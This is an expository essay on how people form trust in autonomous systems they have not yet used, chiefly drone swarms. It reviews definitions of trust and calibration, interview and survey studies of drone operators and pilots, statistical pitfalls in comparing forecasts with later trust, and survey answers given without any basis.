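# Trust in autonomous systems before and after using them

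## What it means to trust a machine you have never operated

Trust in automation is a subject within human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. Researchers examine when people hand a task to a machine, when they take it back, and whether they are right to do so. People sometimes trust machines too much and sometimes too little. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of this research, describes pilots who failed to take over while the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and a ship's crew who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until they ran aground. It also describes paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

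Those people had the machine in front of them, but designers often need to ask about trust earlier. In a drone swarm, for example, several drones coordinate towards a common goal while one person supervises them as a group. Designers would like to know what would make that person trust the swarm. The obvious people to ask are experienced drone pilots, but very few have flown a swarm. Parnell, Fischer and colleagues (2022) asked six drone operators for *Trustworthy UAV Relationships*. None had flown a swarm, so their answers were hypothetical. Whether a designer should act on such answers depends on what they are about.

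### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and calibration

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, here an autonomous system, will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, call this the most widely adopted definition. In the scheme that Lee and See borrow from social psychology, beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, which shapes an intention, which turns into behaviour if circumstances allow. Other writers define trust as the intention (a willingness to make oneself vulnerable) or even as the behaviour. So a questionnaire item such as "I would let the swarm search on its own" measures trust if trust is an intention, but only something closely related to trust if it is an attitude.

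In a hypothetical case, a mountain-rescue officer supervises eight drones searching a hillside for a missing walker. Their heat cameras detect a person 95% of the time over open ground and 60% of the time under trees. Those detection rates and the swarm's other limits make up its trustworthiness, which is how far it deserves her trust, whatever anyone thinks of it. Her trust is her attitude towards the swarm, an expectation that it will find the walker if the walker is there. Reliance is what she does, which may be to leave the drones to search, accept their all-clear, send someone to check, or take over a drone by hand.

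Calibration is how closely her trust matches the swarm's trustworthiness. If she trusts an all-clear from the wood as much as one from the meadow, she overtrusts the swarm under trees. If she doubts it so much over the meadow that she flies each drone across by hand, she undertrusts it there (Lee and See call this distrust), and the search takes longer. Her reliance on the swarm may also not match her trust in it. She may trust it but leave it in its case because setting it up would use the last of the daylight, or doubt it but launch it anyway because she has nobody else to send.

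Lee and See add two refinements that a single score doesn't capture. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in what the machine can do. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability barely changes trust. Specificity is whether a person's trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. An officer who gives the swarm 5 out of 7 overall may trust it too little in the meadow and too much in the wood, and the two errors cancel out in her score.

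### What can exist before first use

Much research on automated vehicles uses Hoff and Bashir's 2015 model, which divides trust into layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which is fairly stable and varies with age, culture and personality. Initial learned trust is based on what a person learns about a particular system before using it, from manuals, news reports and other people. Dynamic learned trust develops as the person uses that system. Situational trust is a person's trust at a particular moment and in a particular setting, and it depends on the weather, the task, the person's self-confidence and how the system is behaving.

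A pilot who has never used a swarm can have a disposition to trust it and some initial learned trust, but not dynamic learned trust. Situational trust is harder to place because it depends partly on how the swarm behaves in a given situation. She can imagine a gusty evening over a wood, but she has to make up what the swarm would do. Walker and colleagues, several of whom have used versions of the model, complain that it draws no clear line between situational and learned trust and that researchers confuse the two terms. They propose a simpler split between expectations, which exist before use and consist of dispositional and initial learned trust, and calibration, which comes with use and covers situational and dynamic learned trust.

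Evidence for the layers came late. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The More You Know*, wrote that neither Hoff and Bashir's theory nor Lee and See's had yet been empirically validated. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites 2024 work by Loizaga and colleagues as support, particularly for the idea that dispositional and learned trust operate by different mechanisms.

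Lee and See sort the grounds for trusting a machine into performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). Before using a machine, a person has seen little or nothing of its performance but may have a clear statement of its purpose. When Muir and Moray gave operators a written description of what some automation was for, the operators started with a high level of trust based on purpose, something close to faith. They judged its dependability and predictability later. Reputation, gossip and comparison with familiar machines also contribute to trust before use.

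A drone pilot's experience with single drones is an imperfect guide to whether she should trust a swarm. In *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, Hussein and Abbass (2018) distinguish controlling a robot's individual actions from supervising a mission, and they favour giving people who work with swarms more of the supervising. A pilot who has mostly flown by hand would be new to this role as well as to the swarm. Even if she rates her trust at 5 both before and after flying a swarm, she may have quite different reasons for each rating.

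### Ratings, forecasts and experience

Hypothetical trust is any judgement of trust in a system the person has not used. Initial trust is a hypothetical rating that a person gives just before first use, about how they feel at that moment. A trust forecast is a prediction of how much the person will trust the system, or rely on it, after using it. Experienced trust is the trust they report or show after using it. The literature uses these terms more loosely. *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust* (Cui, Tu and Itoh, 2023) applies "initial trust" to 206 Japanese drivers' ratings of fully self-driving cars that no company yet sells. Under the definitions here, those ratings are hypothetical trust but not initial trust, because the drivers were not about to use the cars.

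An initial rating records how far people trust a system now, though it is easily mistaken for a forecast of later trust. Cui and colleagues asked their drivers, in the present tense, how far they trust the system. Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), who study predictions of feelings in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, used one item to ask people how they felt "right now" and another to ask how they thought they would feel tomorrow.

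Suppose a cautious pilot rates her trust in a swarm at 2 today, because she has seen nothing of it, and forecasts that her rating will be 5 after ten flights, because she expects it to work. After those flights she reports 5. Her trust has risen by three points, exactly as she forecast. Researchers who had recorded only the 2 and the 5 might wrongly conclude that pilots cannot tell in advance how far they will trust a swarm.

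Initial ratings can still be predictive. Cui and colleagues describe a study by Merritt and Ilgen in which people who started with more trust in an automated weapons detector also finished with more and were more willing to use it. The study followed the same people from before use to after, which is fairly close to the evidence one would want, but the researchers did not ask them to predict their later trust.

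### Four tests of a credible judgement

A judgement about an unused system could deserve belief in several senses, and it may do well in one and badly in another. Four tests cover them:

1. It is a stable answer to a question the person understands.
2. It predicts the person's later trust.
3. It predicts the person's later reliance.
4. It matches the system's real reliability.

Stability comes first because an answer that drifts from week to week without new information is a poor guide. Kraus et al. describe early trust in a new technology as vague, unstable and quick to change with new information, and say that it settles with use. Even people's general trust in others shifts. Lee and See report that answers to a well-known questionnaire measuring it correlated at 0.56 over seven months, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same place relative to everyone else. An opinion about a machine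 one has never seen is unlikely to be steadier.

People may also misunderstand what they are being asked to judge. A pilot asked about trusting a "swarm" may picture drones that each follow a preset route, when the question is about drones that divide the work among themselves. People can also mistake which period they are supposed to judge. *Accuracy and artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) suggests that people in emotion research may make a similar mistake. When asked how they will feel in general after an event, they may instead say how they will feel about the event. Likewise, a pilot asked about a two-hour flight might answer about the minute in which a drone fails.

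People who distrust a system tend not to use it, so they never see it work and their trust has no chance to grow. This follows from what Lee and See call the closed loop between trust and reliance. The effect should be strongest with machines that carry out actions, such as an automatic pump controller, because a person can watch them work only by relying on them. Two operators who start with nearly equal trust may therefore diverge if one switches the system on and comes to trust it more while the other stays with manual control. The loop also complicates predictions of later trust, because a pilot who predicts low trust can make the prediction come true by leaving the swarm on the ground. A fair test would have all pilots fly it for the same set period, whatever they predicted.

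Later reliance must be checked separately because, according to Lee and See, trust guides reliance but doesn't completely determine it. Reliance also depends on self-confidence, so operators who are sure of their own skill and unsure of the machine lean towards manual control. People's behaviour can even contradict their stated preferences. Lee and See cite experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but then neglected the automated aids more.

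Whether a pilot's trust matches a machine's real reliability is a different kind of question from whether she predicted that trust correctly, because the answer depends on the machine as well as on her. If she forecasts a trust rating of 7, later reports 7, and leaves everything to a swarm that misses one walker in three, she has predicted her own trust perfectly but misjudged the swarm. If she instead forecasts 3 and reports 6 after a month of uneventful flights, her forecast may have been about right for the machine, and her later rating may be overtrust. The gap between the two ratings does not show which was the better judgement.

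That match is harder to measure than to define. No rule converts a trust rating of 5 on a 7-point scale into a detection rate, and Walker and colleagues observe that researchers who study driving more often assess calibration by judgement than quantify it. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by asking people to estimate how often the system will succeed and comparing the estimate with its record. They can also vary the system's reliability and see whether trust changes with it.

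### Why averages cannot settle the question

Forecasts can predict later trust in two senses, which Moeck and colleagues call absolute and relative accuracy. Absolute accuracy is how close forecasts are to outcomes. Relative accuracy is how well the two correlate, that is, whether higher forecasts go with higher outcomes. In their example, a person whose mood is usually 50 out of 100 forecasts 80 and then reports 60. Her forecast was 20 points too high, but she was right that she would feel better than usual.

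An invented example with four pilots and a 7-point trust scale shows how far forecasts of trust can differ from ratings after use. It has two cases, in which the forecasts are the same and only the ratings differ.

| | Forecast | Rating after use, case A | Rating after use, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Pilot 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Pilot 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Pilot 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
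| Average error (rating minus forecast) | | +1 | 0 |
| Average size of error, ignoring sign | | 1 | 2 |
| Correlation with forecast | | +1 | −1 |

The correlation depends on how far each number is above or below the average of its column. For the forecasts, these distances are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. In case A the later ratings have the same distances, so multiplying each pair and adding the products gives 2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25 = 5. The correlation is this total divided by the largest total that columns with this much spread could produce, which is also 5, so it is +1. In case B the later ratings' distances run in the opposite order, so the products add up to −5 and the correlation is −1.

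In case A, every pilot's forecast was one point too low, but the forecasts are still very useful because a designer who knows about the error can add one point to each and get that pilot's later trust exactly. In case B, the average forecast matches the group's average later trust exactly, but every individual forecast is misleading, and the pilot who expected to trust the swarm least trusts it most. A designer who gave extra training in the swarm's limits to the pilots with the highest forecasts would train the wrong people.

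Suppose a published study gives only the averages, 4.5 before use and 5.5 after. Case A fits those figures, but so do later ratings of 7, 6, 5 and 4, which correlate with the forecasts at −1. The averages are the same whether the people who forecast the most trust end up trusting the system the most or the least. If one group forecasts and a different group uses the system, the correlation can't be calculated at all, because nobody has given both ratings.

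The distinction between level and ordering has already changed psychologists' long-held view that people are bad at predicting their emotions. The Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?* reports that Mathieu and Gosling reanalyzed the raw data from 11 studies and found that people tended to get the level wrong but the ordering right.

A high correlation between forecasts and outcomes can also mislead, because some people give generous ratings to everything, before and after, and that habit alone will produce a correlation across a group. Moeck and colleagues could separate this habit from foresight because their 209 participants made a new forecast each day. Someone who forecast pleasant feelings 10 points above other people's later reported feelings about 8 points above theirs. When the same person forecast a day 10 points better than their own usual,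 it turned out less than 3 points better. A designer choosing between two swarm interfaces needs this weaker, within-person foresight, because the question is which interface the same pilot will come to trust more.

Most research on trust in technology does not collect the data needed to compare each person's trust before and after use. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026), a study of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, measures trust once and notes that most studies of technology acceptance do the same. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) defends measuring trust before any interaction, as a baseline that helps designers foresee problems. That is a reasonable hope, but it assumes that people's answers before use predict their answers afterward. To test this, researchers would have to ask each person the same question before and after they use the system, and report the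 correlation between the answers alongside the averages.

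## Interviews and surveys of people who have not used the system

Researchers who interview people only once, before they have used a system, cannot calculate that correlation. Such interviews may still show what people mean when they talk about trusting the system, and whether any of it amounts to a trust forecast. The six drone operators whom Parnell and colleagues interviewed are a useful case because they had first-hand experience with single drones but had never flown a swarm.

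### Six drone operators

The six participants were men aged 26 to 52. Three had an academic background, two an industrial one and one a military one. They had flown drones for between 6 and 400 hours. The average was 90 hours, but the man with 400 had taken part in military trials overseas, and the other five averaged about 28. Some had flown little but, because of their jobs, knew a good deal about how drones work.

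The interviews followed the Schema World Action Research Method, which Katherine Plant, one of the paper's authors, had developed with another researcher to study how airline pilots make decisions. It is based on the idea that people form expectations from experience, act on them, and revise them in response to what happens next. Each operator described a flight from his own experience and then answered questions about what he knew, what information he had and what he did. Three described searches, and three described collecting data or samples from places such as rainforests and volcanoes.

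Parnell and colleagues added questions about trust, adapted from existing questionnaires. They asked whether the operator could recall a moment when he did not trust the drone, whether he would have any reason not to trust it in future, and how his trust could change during an operation. The last two questions are close to requests for a trust forecast, but they concern a drone the operator had already flown. The published list of prompts contains no questions about swarms, but in the final part of the interview, the interviewer invited each man to give his thoughts on them in light of what he had said about his own flights.

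The main researcher then sorted the transcripts into the method's 29 themes, such as "direct past experience" and "display indications". Two other specialists sorted about a tenth of the material to check whether they would sort it the same way. At first, one agreed with the main researcher on 42.1% of it and the other on 39.9%. After a discussion, agreement rose to 71.8% and 64.8%. By then the specialists had heard the main researcher's reasons, so the higher figures do not measure independent agreement.

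The paper also gives two values of Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, and these are much higher, at 0.96 and 0.94. They cannot describe the same data. The formula is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

and its result can never exceed the observed agreement. If coders would agree 5% of the time by chance, an observed agreement of 71.8% gives (0.718 − 0.05) / 0.95, or about 0.70. Perhaps the software worked out the kappas over different units of text. The percentages are the safer guide, and they suggest that the borders between themes are blurred.

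The researchers counted 154 references to trust in single drones and 48 to trust in swarms. The table lists some of the themes and each one's share of its column's total.

| Theme | Single drones | Swarms |
|---|---|---|
| Direct past experience | 23 (15%) | 4 (8%) |
| Status of the drone | 17 (11%) | 5 (10%) |
| Factual knowledge of the system | 15 (10%) | 4 (8%) |
| State of the technology | 10 (6%) | 8 (17%) |
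| Diagnosing a problem as it happens | 4 (3%) | 4 (8%) |
| All themes | 154 | 48 |

The men talked about swarms only in the last part of each interview, so they made fewer remarks of nearly every kind. This accounts for most of the fall in "direct past experience" from 23 references to 4. If this theme had shrunk in line with the total, it would have had about 7 references (23 × 48/154), which leaves a shortfall of about three that never having flown a swarm might explain. The remarks are also not independent of one another. Of the 16 sample quotations about swarms, one operator supplied seven, and two of the six men supplied none.

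The theme "direct past experience" oddly has references for swarms. The paper's example is one man's expectation that people will trust and use swarms more as they gain confidence in them. The themes were made for events that pilots remember, and none covers expectations about the future.

### What the operators expected

The operators' remarks about swarms fall into five groups, and only some of them are predictions about trust.

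| What they expressed | What kind of statement it is | How researchers could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt that a swarm works as a unit | Hypothetical trust, as it stands today | Compare it with the swarm's performance |
| Worry about one drone failing | A need for information, with a hint that trust would fall | Make one drone fail and ask about trust in the others |
| Fear of overload | A forecast of workload | Measure workload as the number of drones grows |
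| Need to see the swarm's status | A design requirement | Let people fly with and without the display |
| Trust grows with use | A trust forecast | Ask the same people before and after they fly |

The men doubted the technology as they knew it. One said he would be very concerned if told that a drone could avoid other aircraft by itself, because such systems are difficult to get working. He might be right about today's equipment and still come to trust a later version that worked.

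The table's only plain forecast about trust is one operator's statement that trust grows with use. It is weak because he was talking about people in general, did not say how much trust would grow or over what period, and assumed that somebody would first have worked through the technical problems. Almost any later rise in trust would fit the forecast, and if trust did not rise, one could always say that problems remained.

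The same man made a more testable prediction. He said that if all the drones in a swarm dropped to the ground when a crewed aircraft approached, an operator who did not understand what was happening would find it disconcerting. His answer gave researchers an event, a reaction and a remedy to study, which a trust rating would not have done. They could stage such a landing in a simulator, brief half the operators beforehand, and compare how trust changed in the two groups.

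Research on people who do supervise several machines has examined a related problem, the pull-down effect, in which people lose trust in reliable parts of a system because one part is unreliable. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics of trust* (Dolan, 2024) describes research on this effect with fighter pilots and simulated drones. The six operators' worry about a single failure was broader. One wanted to know, if something failed, what it would do next and what all the other drones would do. Another asked how he was supposed to deal with one stray drone while managing the other nine.

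A design requirement can be sound even if nobody can predict their own trust. A person who has to step in when a drone fails needs to know that it has failed, whatever effect that has on trust. But requirements often rest on an unstated prediction that people who get the information will trust the system more. A display that shows every lost link and flat battery could just as well lower trust, which would be appropriate if the swarm is unreliable.

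The requirements also conflict. One operator wanted the system to manage itself as far as possible so that the user would not have to worry about it. The man who wanted to know what every drone would do after a failure also warned against giving people too much information. Neither the operators nor the designer can know how much information is too much until the operators have flown with a particular display.

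Parnell and colleagues added the two sets of counts together and based their recommendations on the nine most frequent themes. They recommend extensive training in low-pressure settings, clear feedback on the drones' status, and official standards. The recommendations for swarms rest mostly on what the men said about single drones, which accounted for about 73% of the references to those nine themes. The researchers call for a larger sample and for tests in realistic or simulated conditions.

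### Planning with an imaginary swarm

People give more detail when asked to plan a job with a drone swarm than when asked for their thoughts about swarms. Bjurling, Granlund and colleagues (2020), in *Drone Swarms in Forest Firefighting*, held workshops with eight members of two Swedish fire departments that already used single drones. Three were unit commanders and five were firefighters trained as drone operators. They used a map and small plastic cubes to describe how they would fight a forest fire with the equipment they had. Then they described how they would fight the same fire if they also had a swarm with cameras, heat sensors and searchlights.

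In their plan, the swarm forms a line several kilometres long and sweeps an area at high risk of fire. When one drone detects a possible fire, others come to verify it and the rest close the gap in the line. Large drones drop water either along a line the operator draws on a tablet or on flames they detect on their own, and they use the firefighters' positions to avoid dousing them. After the main fire is out, the swarm looks for hot patches, but crews on the ground still inspect the area to confirm it is clear.

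The researchers did not measure trust, but the plan includes several decisions about when to rely on the swarm. The firefighters would leave detection to the swarm and let it drop water near their colleagues, but they would check the all-clear themselves. A later study could compare these choices with what the same crews do once they have a real swarm. The choices are easier to check than a trust rating because they specify who does each task.

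The firefighters seem far more willing to rely on a swarm than the six operators were, but the difference may come from the questions. The workshop leaders told the firefighters to assume they had the swarm and asked what they would do with it, and every drone works as intended in the published scenario. The interviewer in the other study asked how trust might play a role, which encourages people to think of reasons for doubt. The same person might well give both answers if asked both questions.

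Bjurling and colleagues connect their work with what other researchers call the envisioned world problem. A new technology changes the work it enters, often in ways nobody intended, so people imagine using it in a job that will no longer exist in the same form. They also imagine the future work differently from one another, and each version is vague and may conflict with evidence about how such technology affects people. Those who favour a version may become too sure that they have foreseen all its consequences. The Swedish scenario includes such a change in the work. The operator now often lands the drone and sends it up again every 10 to 15 minutes to refresh the overhead view, but with the imagined swarm would switch between the whole group, smaller groups, single drones and their cameras while keeping track of the rest. A year of flying one drone gives a firefighter little idea of how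 tiring that would be or how it would affect their trust.

In *Industry Led Use-Case Development for Human-Swarm Operations*, Clark, Naiseh and colleagues asked 11 professionals who developed, operated or managed uncrewed vehicles about trust. Several of these researchers also worked on the interviews with the six operators. Three groups of participants each invented a mission and listed the main factors that might affect trust in the swarm during it. The researchers combined the missions into one, in which a swarm looks for survivors after a hurricane. The combined mission specifies what information the swarm should give people, such as its level of certainty that it has identified an object, the state of its batteries and connections, and its next planned action. If communication fails, the drones follow instructions that the operator set beforehand. Designers can use these findings to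 decide what to display, but not to predict whether an operator who sees that information would trust the swarm.

### Pilots who remembered real interventions

In *Avoiding automation surprise*, Grindley, Phillips and colleagues (2025) used the same interview method, with the added trust questions, to ask about past events. They interviewed nine pilots of medium and large drones, five flying for the Royal Air Force and four for companies, who had logged 527 hours on average. Each pilot described one occasion when they had chosen to intervene in automated flight, for instance to avoid bad weather, and another when the system had prompted them to intervene, for instance after a sensor or an engine failed.

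The researchers marked which remarks went with more trust and which with less. Past experience was the most frequent theme where trust was high, with 14 references. Usually the pilot had seen the system work or recover from a failure. Where trust was low, the most frequent theme was not knowing enough about how the system worked, with 17 references, and missing information had another 9.

In the interviews with the six operators, lack of knowledge and missing information were each coded once when the men discussed trust in single drones and never when they discussed swarms, which is surprising because they knew least about swarms. Someone who imagines a machine may fill in its behaviour without noticing and so not feel the lack of knowledge, whereas a pilot feels it as soon as the aircraft does something inexplicable. But this comparison is only a hint, because the nine pilots flew different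 aircraft and talked at length about moments when something had gone wrong. The themes also overlap, so some of the worries about swarms that were coded as "diagnosis" could have been coded as lack of knowledge. Grindley and colleagues report a kappa of 0.51 for their coding, which is moderate agreement.

The pilots also recalled details that a single trust rating would miss. One said they would not have trusted the aircraft at the time because it was unclear what it was doing, but that thinking back over a scenario and working out why it had happened repaired the trust. Another doubted that the automation would cope with bad sensor data, and gave the aircraft more airspeed to protect it without taking over completely. Pilots also said they often had to let the automation carry on because they could not fly the drone by hand. A prediction that they would rely on it would therefore have been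 correct whether or not they trusted it.

The pilots described trust they had experienced, but they did so from memory, and a pilot who knows how an incident ended may remember being more or less confident than they were. The researchers also asked for events that had not ended in a crash or other bad outcome. Nobody had recorded what the nine pilots expected before they first flew these drones, so their accounts cannot show whether they had foreseen any of what they described.

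Several of the nine interviewees had flown crewed aircraft, and the interviews suggested that pilots trusted drones less than the crewed aircraft they had flown. Grindley, Cherrett and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the relationship between operator experience, propensity to trust automation and perceived system trustworthiness*, followed this up with an online survey of 38 drone operators. They compared operators with at least 100 hours in crewed aircraft to those with fewer. The two groups did not differ in their general tendency to trust automation, but the operators with more crewed flying rated drones as significantly less trustworthy.

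One explanation is that people judge a machine against the one they know best. A former airline pilot is used to feeling the aircraft move and hearing its engines, and may find a drone's screen a poor substitute. But the survey collected each person's ratings only once, so it cannot rule out other explanations. Pilots with a background in crewed flying may operate different drones or do more dangerous work with them. The lower rating also does not show which group's trust is better calibrated.

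If the comparison explanation is right, it matters even more for people who have not used a system, because they have little else to base their ratings on. The mountain-rescue officer might rate the same unseen swarm highly if she compares it with volunteers walking in a line through the dark, and poorly if she compares it with the single drone she flies every week. Unless interviewers ask what each officer is comparing the swarm with, they cannot tell whether two officers who rate it differently disagree about the swarm itself.

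### Surveys of pilots and passengers

Kranich, Sen and Pötters (2026), in *Pilot Acceptance of Reduced Crew Operations in Commercial Aviation*, surveyed 125 current, former and trainee commercial pilots about flying airliners with fewer people in the cockpit. The survey covered two proposals, one in which one of the two pilots leaves the cockpit to rest during the cruise and one with a single pilot for the whole flight. Willingness to fly under these arrangements averaged 2.12 out of 5 for the resting pilot and 1.59 for the single pilot. About 81% of respondents rejected the idea of smaller crews overall.

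The pilots clearly understood what they were judging, because they rated the two proposals very differently instead of rejecting both. Their written comments also suggest this. Many attached conditions to the resting-pilot proposal, such as highly reliable automation and support from the ground, and many worried about emergencies in which nobody would be there to check the one remaining pilot. These answers therefore do fairly well on the understanding part of the first of the four tests, but nobody asked the pilots again later to see whether their answers were stable.

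In Kranich and colleagues' survey, pilots with more trust in automation were more willing to accept smaller crews, but the correlation was only 0.32. A pilot might trust the automation completely and still refuse to fly alone, out of concern about fatigue or because a second person catches mistakes. Flight experience had almost no relation to acceptance (−0.085), but this was experience of ordinary flying, so using the new arrangement could still change opinions. Kranich and colleagues note that single-pilot flying already exists in parts of business aviation, and they found no significant difference between pilots with and without a business-aviation background. This is the closest their survey comes to comparing users with non-users, but a business pilot may never have flown alone.

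A survey of officers or cadets about autonomous weapons has to separate trust from moral objection. A cadet who says she would not trust such a weapon may doubt that it can tell a soldier from a civilian, believe that no machine should decide to kill anyone, or both. Months of accurate performance in exercises might remove her doubt, but they would give her no reason to drop the moral objection. If the questionnaire has only one item on trust, how well her answer predicts her later trust could depend on which of these she had in mind.

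Researchers can compare people who have ridden in driverless taxis with people who have not. But people who already trust the cars are more likely to choose to ride, so the difference between the groups may not match the change in one person's trust before and after riding. Higher trust among riders therefore does not by itself show that people underestimate how much they will trust the cars.

An invented example shows how large the resulting error can be. Of 100 people in a city, 50 rate their trust in self-driving taxis at 5 on a 7-point scale and 50 rate it at 3. Four in five of the more trusting people take a ride, but only one in five of the others do, and riding changes nobody's mind. The riders are then 40 people at 5 and 10 at 3, an average of 4.6. The non-riders are 10 people at 5 and 40 at 3, an average of 3.4. A survey would find riders 1.2 points more trusting, although the ride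 had no effect.

People's choice of whether to keep riding can also hide a real effect of experience on trust. If a frightening ride puts some people off for good and the survey counts only regular passengers as riders, the rider group will exclude people whose trust fell. Adjusting for age or income would not solve either problem, because neither shows how much people trusted the taxis beforehand. Researchers would have to record that trust before the first ride, or give free rides to people picked at random. Drone operators have less choice than taxi passengers because an employer usually decides what they use, but those who dislike the equipment can still change jobs before they are surveyed.

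### Answers without a basis

Pollsters have found that people will give opinions even on things that do not exist. Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986), in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, asked about three invented public issues and varied the form of the question between groups. They concluded that people answer largely because of pressure from how interviewers word questions and handle a "don't know". In a series of such surveys from their university, 20% to 40% of Americans were willing to give an opinion on laws they had never heard of, according to The Huffington Post. Survey researchers call such answers nonattitudes, and Smith (1981) reviewed work on them in *Nonattitudes* for a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences.

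*Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) discusses earlier American research in which about a third of people gave an opinion on an obscure or invented law, but only about one in ten did so when the interviewer first offered "no opinion" as an answer. Surveys of drone pilots about swarms can easily offer the same option. If a trust scale offers only the numbers 1 to 7, a pilot with no opinion about swarms must either choose a number or skip the question.

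Answers to questions about made-up policies are not random. When The Huffington Post and the polling firm YouGov repeated the experiment with the imaginary Public Affairs Act of 1975, Republicans were over ten times more likely than Democrats to disagree with the president about it. They had no view of the act, so they answered from their view of the president. Sturgis and Smith found that a significant minority of Britons would also judge policies that did not exist, and argue that people work out what the question probably means and then answer that.

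A pilot who is asked about trusting a swarm but has never seen one may report her attitude towards automation in general, or towards the last drone that performed badly for her. Her answer could be quite stable and could even partly predict her later trust, because she will still have the same general tendency to trust machines when she flies the swarm. But the answer would not be about the swarm, so it would hardly change with the interface and could not help a designer choose between interfaces.

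Being interested in a subject doesn't stop people from answering questions about things that don't exist, either. In Britain, Sturgis and Smith found that people who said they were more interested in politics were more likely to give opinions on fictitious policies, while those who knew more about politics were somewhat less likely to. UnHerd (2021) reports a similar finding by Roosmarijn de Geus and Jane Green, who asked people whether they had heard of various new political parties, some of them invented, and found that following politics closely did not guarantee accurate answers. Experienced drone pilots are interested in drones and also know a lot about them. They may be quicker to admit what they don't know about swarms because of that knowledge, but being regarded as experts may make it harder for them to admit it.

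Swarms exist, and the six operators could reason about them from what they knew of radio links, batteries and collisions. The interviews also let them explain their answers, so the reader can see that a worry about collision avoidance rests on knowledge of how hard it is to build. If the same operator had only circled a 2 in a poll, the reader couldn't distinguish that answer from a guess.

Some items in trust questionnaires for robots may not fit the robot being rated, and people who can't mark an item as not applicable may choose the neutral midpoint instead. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues, in *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?* (2021), tested this by adding a "not applicable" option. People used it for several items, but their overall trust scores hardly changed when it was available.

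Requiring people to answer items that make no sense for the robot can leave their overall score almost unchanged. Suppose a questionnaire has ten items on a 7-point scale, and a person finds that two of them don't apply to the robot. Her other eight answers average 4.5, so that is her overall score if she can skip the two. If she has to answer every item and marks those two at the midpoint of 4, her score is (8 × 4.5 + 2 × 4) / 10, or 4.4. A researcher who saw only this score would not notice that a fifth of her answers were meaningless, and one who looked at the two items would conclude that she had moderate trust in those respects.

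A questionnaire item may not apply to a robot, or it may apply but the person may know too little about the robot to answer. A pilot might find "The swarm is principled" meaningless. She would understand "The swarm is dependable", but if she has never seen a swarm fly, she has no basis for an answer. A "does not apply" box covers only the meaningless item, so she also needs a box marked "I have no basis to judge". The number of pilots who tick that box before their first flight would be worth reporting, since the average trust rating describes only those who felt able to answer.

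## How people form such judgements, and why they can err

A pilot who has never seen a drone swarm can draw on several sources to predict whether she would trust one. These include her general attitude towards machines, her years of experience with single drones, and her memory of how she responded to other new equipment. She may also have heard about swarms from colleagues or read a specification. Each source helps with some predictions and misleads with others.

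### What a pilot can draw on

People's general attitude towards automation affects what they expect of a machine before they have seen it do anything. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants estimated an AI's accuracy from 0 to 100 before getting any feedback. Their estimates were about 7.3 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of propensity to trust automation, after allowing for differences such as how much they knew about AI. Someone at the top of the scale would therefore expect the same AI to be about 29 points more accurate than someone at the bottom would, so at least one of them must be wrong by about 15 points or more.

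A person's propensity to trust machines still affects their trust after they have used one. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people worked with automation for 40 trials. Those with a greater propensity to trust still trusted it more at the end, although its reliability also affected their trust. A pilot who knows she is slow to trust machines can reasonably predict that she will trust the swarm less than her colleagues do. It is harder to predict how much she will rely on it, since *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which propensity to trust did not predict how much people relied on an AI's help.

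Her experience with single drones should help her judge whatever swarms have in common with them, such as how wind drains a battery, how a ridge blocks a radio link and how little a heat camera picks up under trees. It is a weaker guide to anything that depends on numbers or coordination. If her present drone develops a fault on 2% of flights, and faults occur independently, a swarm of eight such drones will have at least one fault on about 15% of flights (1 − 0.98^8), or one in seven instead of one in fifty. She could easily fail to foresee this. She could also overrate how much each fault matters, because seven drones remain to cover the gap. But if the fault is in software that all eight share, she could lose the whole swarm at once, which is unlike anything she has experienced with single drones.

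People who see a robot do one thing also tend to assume it has the other abilities a human with that skill would have, as Malle, Fischer and colleagues explain in *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*. But a robot that asks how you are may not understand speech at all, and one that can tutor a child may be unable to recognise that the child is choking on a toy. A pilot could make the same mistake about a drone swarm. Human searchers who kept a perfect line across a hillside would probably notice a gully that nobody had walked, but drones can keep a line by following simple distance rules, without any record of the ground they have missed.

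Other people's reports are most useful when those people have flown the same swarm on similar work. A colleague who used it over open moorland can tell an operator little about how it performs over woodland, and one who gave up after a bad first day can't say how it performs in the second month. The news and entertainment media are a poorer guide because, as Malle and colleagues point out, they often exaggerate what robots can do. Hearsay can also offset the effect of direct experience. Lee and See describe research in which false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the delay.

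A technical description helps if the pilot reads it and it gives the swarm's success rate in the conditions she will face. Malle and colleagues expect that people won't read a manual, and they question whether explicit information can correct the impression a robot makes by moving on its own and talking. More general information may have little effect once people see the machine perform. In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust* (2025), Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues showed 70 people videos of automated cars driving with and without errors. One group first learned about the cars' weaknesses and accidents, another about their safety benefits, and a third received no information about risk. The cars' performance significantly affected trust, but the briefings did not. Participants rated the car only after watching it drive, so the briefings could have changed what they expected beforehand.

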